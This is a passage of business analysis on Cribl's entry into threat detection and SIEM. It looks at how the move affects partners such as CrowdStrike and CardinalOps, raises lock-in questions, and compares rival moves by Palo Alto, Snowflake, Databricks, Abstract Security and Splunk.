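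Small detection companies may have more to lose than CrowdStrike, which has many other ways to reach customers. Anvilogic runs detections on data in several storage platforms, and in 2024 it published the paper "Cribl + Anvilogic: Breaking SIEM Lock-In Together" (Anvilogic). In April 2025, Cribl (2025) recommended combining Stream with AlphaSOC to detect threats without indexing terabytes of raw logs in a SIEM. Cribl has since announced its own detections in Stream. A specialist that finds buyers through Cribl may struggle if Cribl starts offering a similar feature.

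Cribl says its platform stays open. In July, it called the platform vendor-agnostic and told customers that CardinalOps would work with the tools they already had. Sharp said in August that security teams did not want to keep sending the same data into "more closed boxes". Cribl still promises in its current profile that customers can route data anywhere, and it says there is no lock-in.

A customer can test part of this claim by sending a copy of its logs to a rival SIEM and checking that the data arrives complete and in a usable format. It is harder to check whether Cribl's advice is neutral. Cribl may be able to see how much data a customer sends to each competitor, which would help it choose when to offer its own SIEM. There is no public evidence that it uses the information this way.

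Even with open data, a customer leaving Cribl would still have to rewrite its detection rules for another SIEM. Cribl could reduce this work by letting customers export rules in Sigma, the open rule format, so buyers should ask whether it does.

Cribl has a financial reason to treat its competitors' customers well. Customers buy Stream, its core product, partly because it works with the SIEM they already have. If Cribl made Stream work less well with other SIEMs, it would risk its main source of revenue to help Detect, a new product. This incentive will weaken if Detect becomes a large part of Cribl's sales.

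No partner appears to have publicly criticized Detect or ended an agreement because of it. This is weak evidence that partners are content, since only two months have passed and such agreements can last for years. Better evidence will be whether CrowdStrike keeps Cribl's technology in CrowdStream and whether SIEM makers still let CardinalOps change rules in their products.

### Rivals' moves into the same market

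Palo Alto Networks may already need Cribl less because it agreed to buy Chronosphere, which sells monitoring software and a telemetry pipeline. With that pipeline, Palo Alto can offer customers its own way to reduce and route data. Both partners have therefore moved into each other's business.

Companies that store and analyze business data have also moved toward security and monitoring. Snowflake agreed to buy Observe, a monitoring company that keeps its customers' telemetry in Snowflake's database. Databricks made a deal for Panther Labs, whose SIEM lets engineers write detection rules as ordinary code. In spring 2026, Databricks also launched Lakewatch, a security product meant to replace older SIEMs, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Cribl stories*. A company that already keeps its business data with one of these firms could add its security logs there and avoid another supplier. Sharp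 replies that his customers want a system made for telemetry and don't want to manage a database.

Abstract Security, another pipeline company, added a SIEM before Cribl did. Founded in 2023, it began with software for streaming security data and launched an AI-based SIEM in February 2026. The system uses AI agents to analyze data as it arrives and routes it to different storage tiers to save money, according to Security Boulevard's *Abstract Security Launches AI SIEM Platform to Analyze Threats In Real Time* (2026). The company reported a 280% increase in new customers in 2025, which may mean little for a startup that began with few. Cribl's advantage over Abstract is its large customer base.

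Splunk has come closest to copying what Cribl bought. It acquired SnapAttack and used it to create Detection Studio, which gives engineers a better view of their detection rules and tracks changes to them. Forrester's *Splunk .conf25* reported in 2025 that the product would arrive in January 2026, and Splunk now lists it among its security products. Forrester also described a premium package that combines the SIEM with automated response, user behavior analysis and threat intelligence management. Splunk customers can therefore get from their existing vendor several functions that Cribl has only announced or has not clearly offered.

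Splunk is also making a broader claim that resembles Cribl's description of its own product as "the AI Platform for Telemetry". *5 Key Takeaways From Splunk .Conf26* (Whiting, 2026) reports that executives at Splunk's September 2026 conference presented Splunk as a data platform for companies' AI systems, not only as a tool for security and monitoring.

For a company that uses only Splunk, Detection Studio may cover enough of what CardinalOps does to make a separate product unnecessary. There is a stronger reason to buy CardinalOps at a company like Repsol, which runs detections on several platforms and needs to see them all in one place. For example, a bank that uses Splunk at headquarters and Microsoft Sentinel in a subsidiary could use CardinalOps to compare the rules in both and find an attack that neither would catch.
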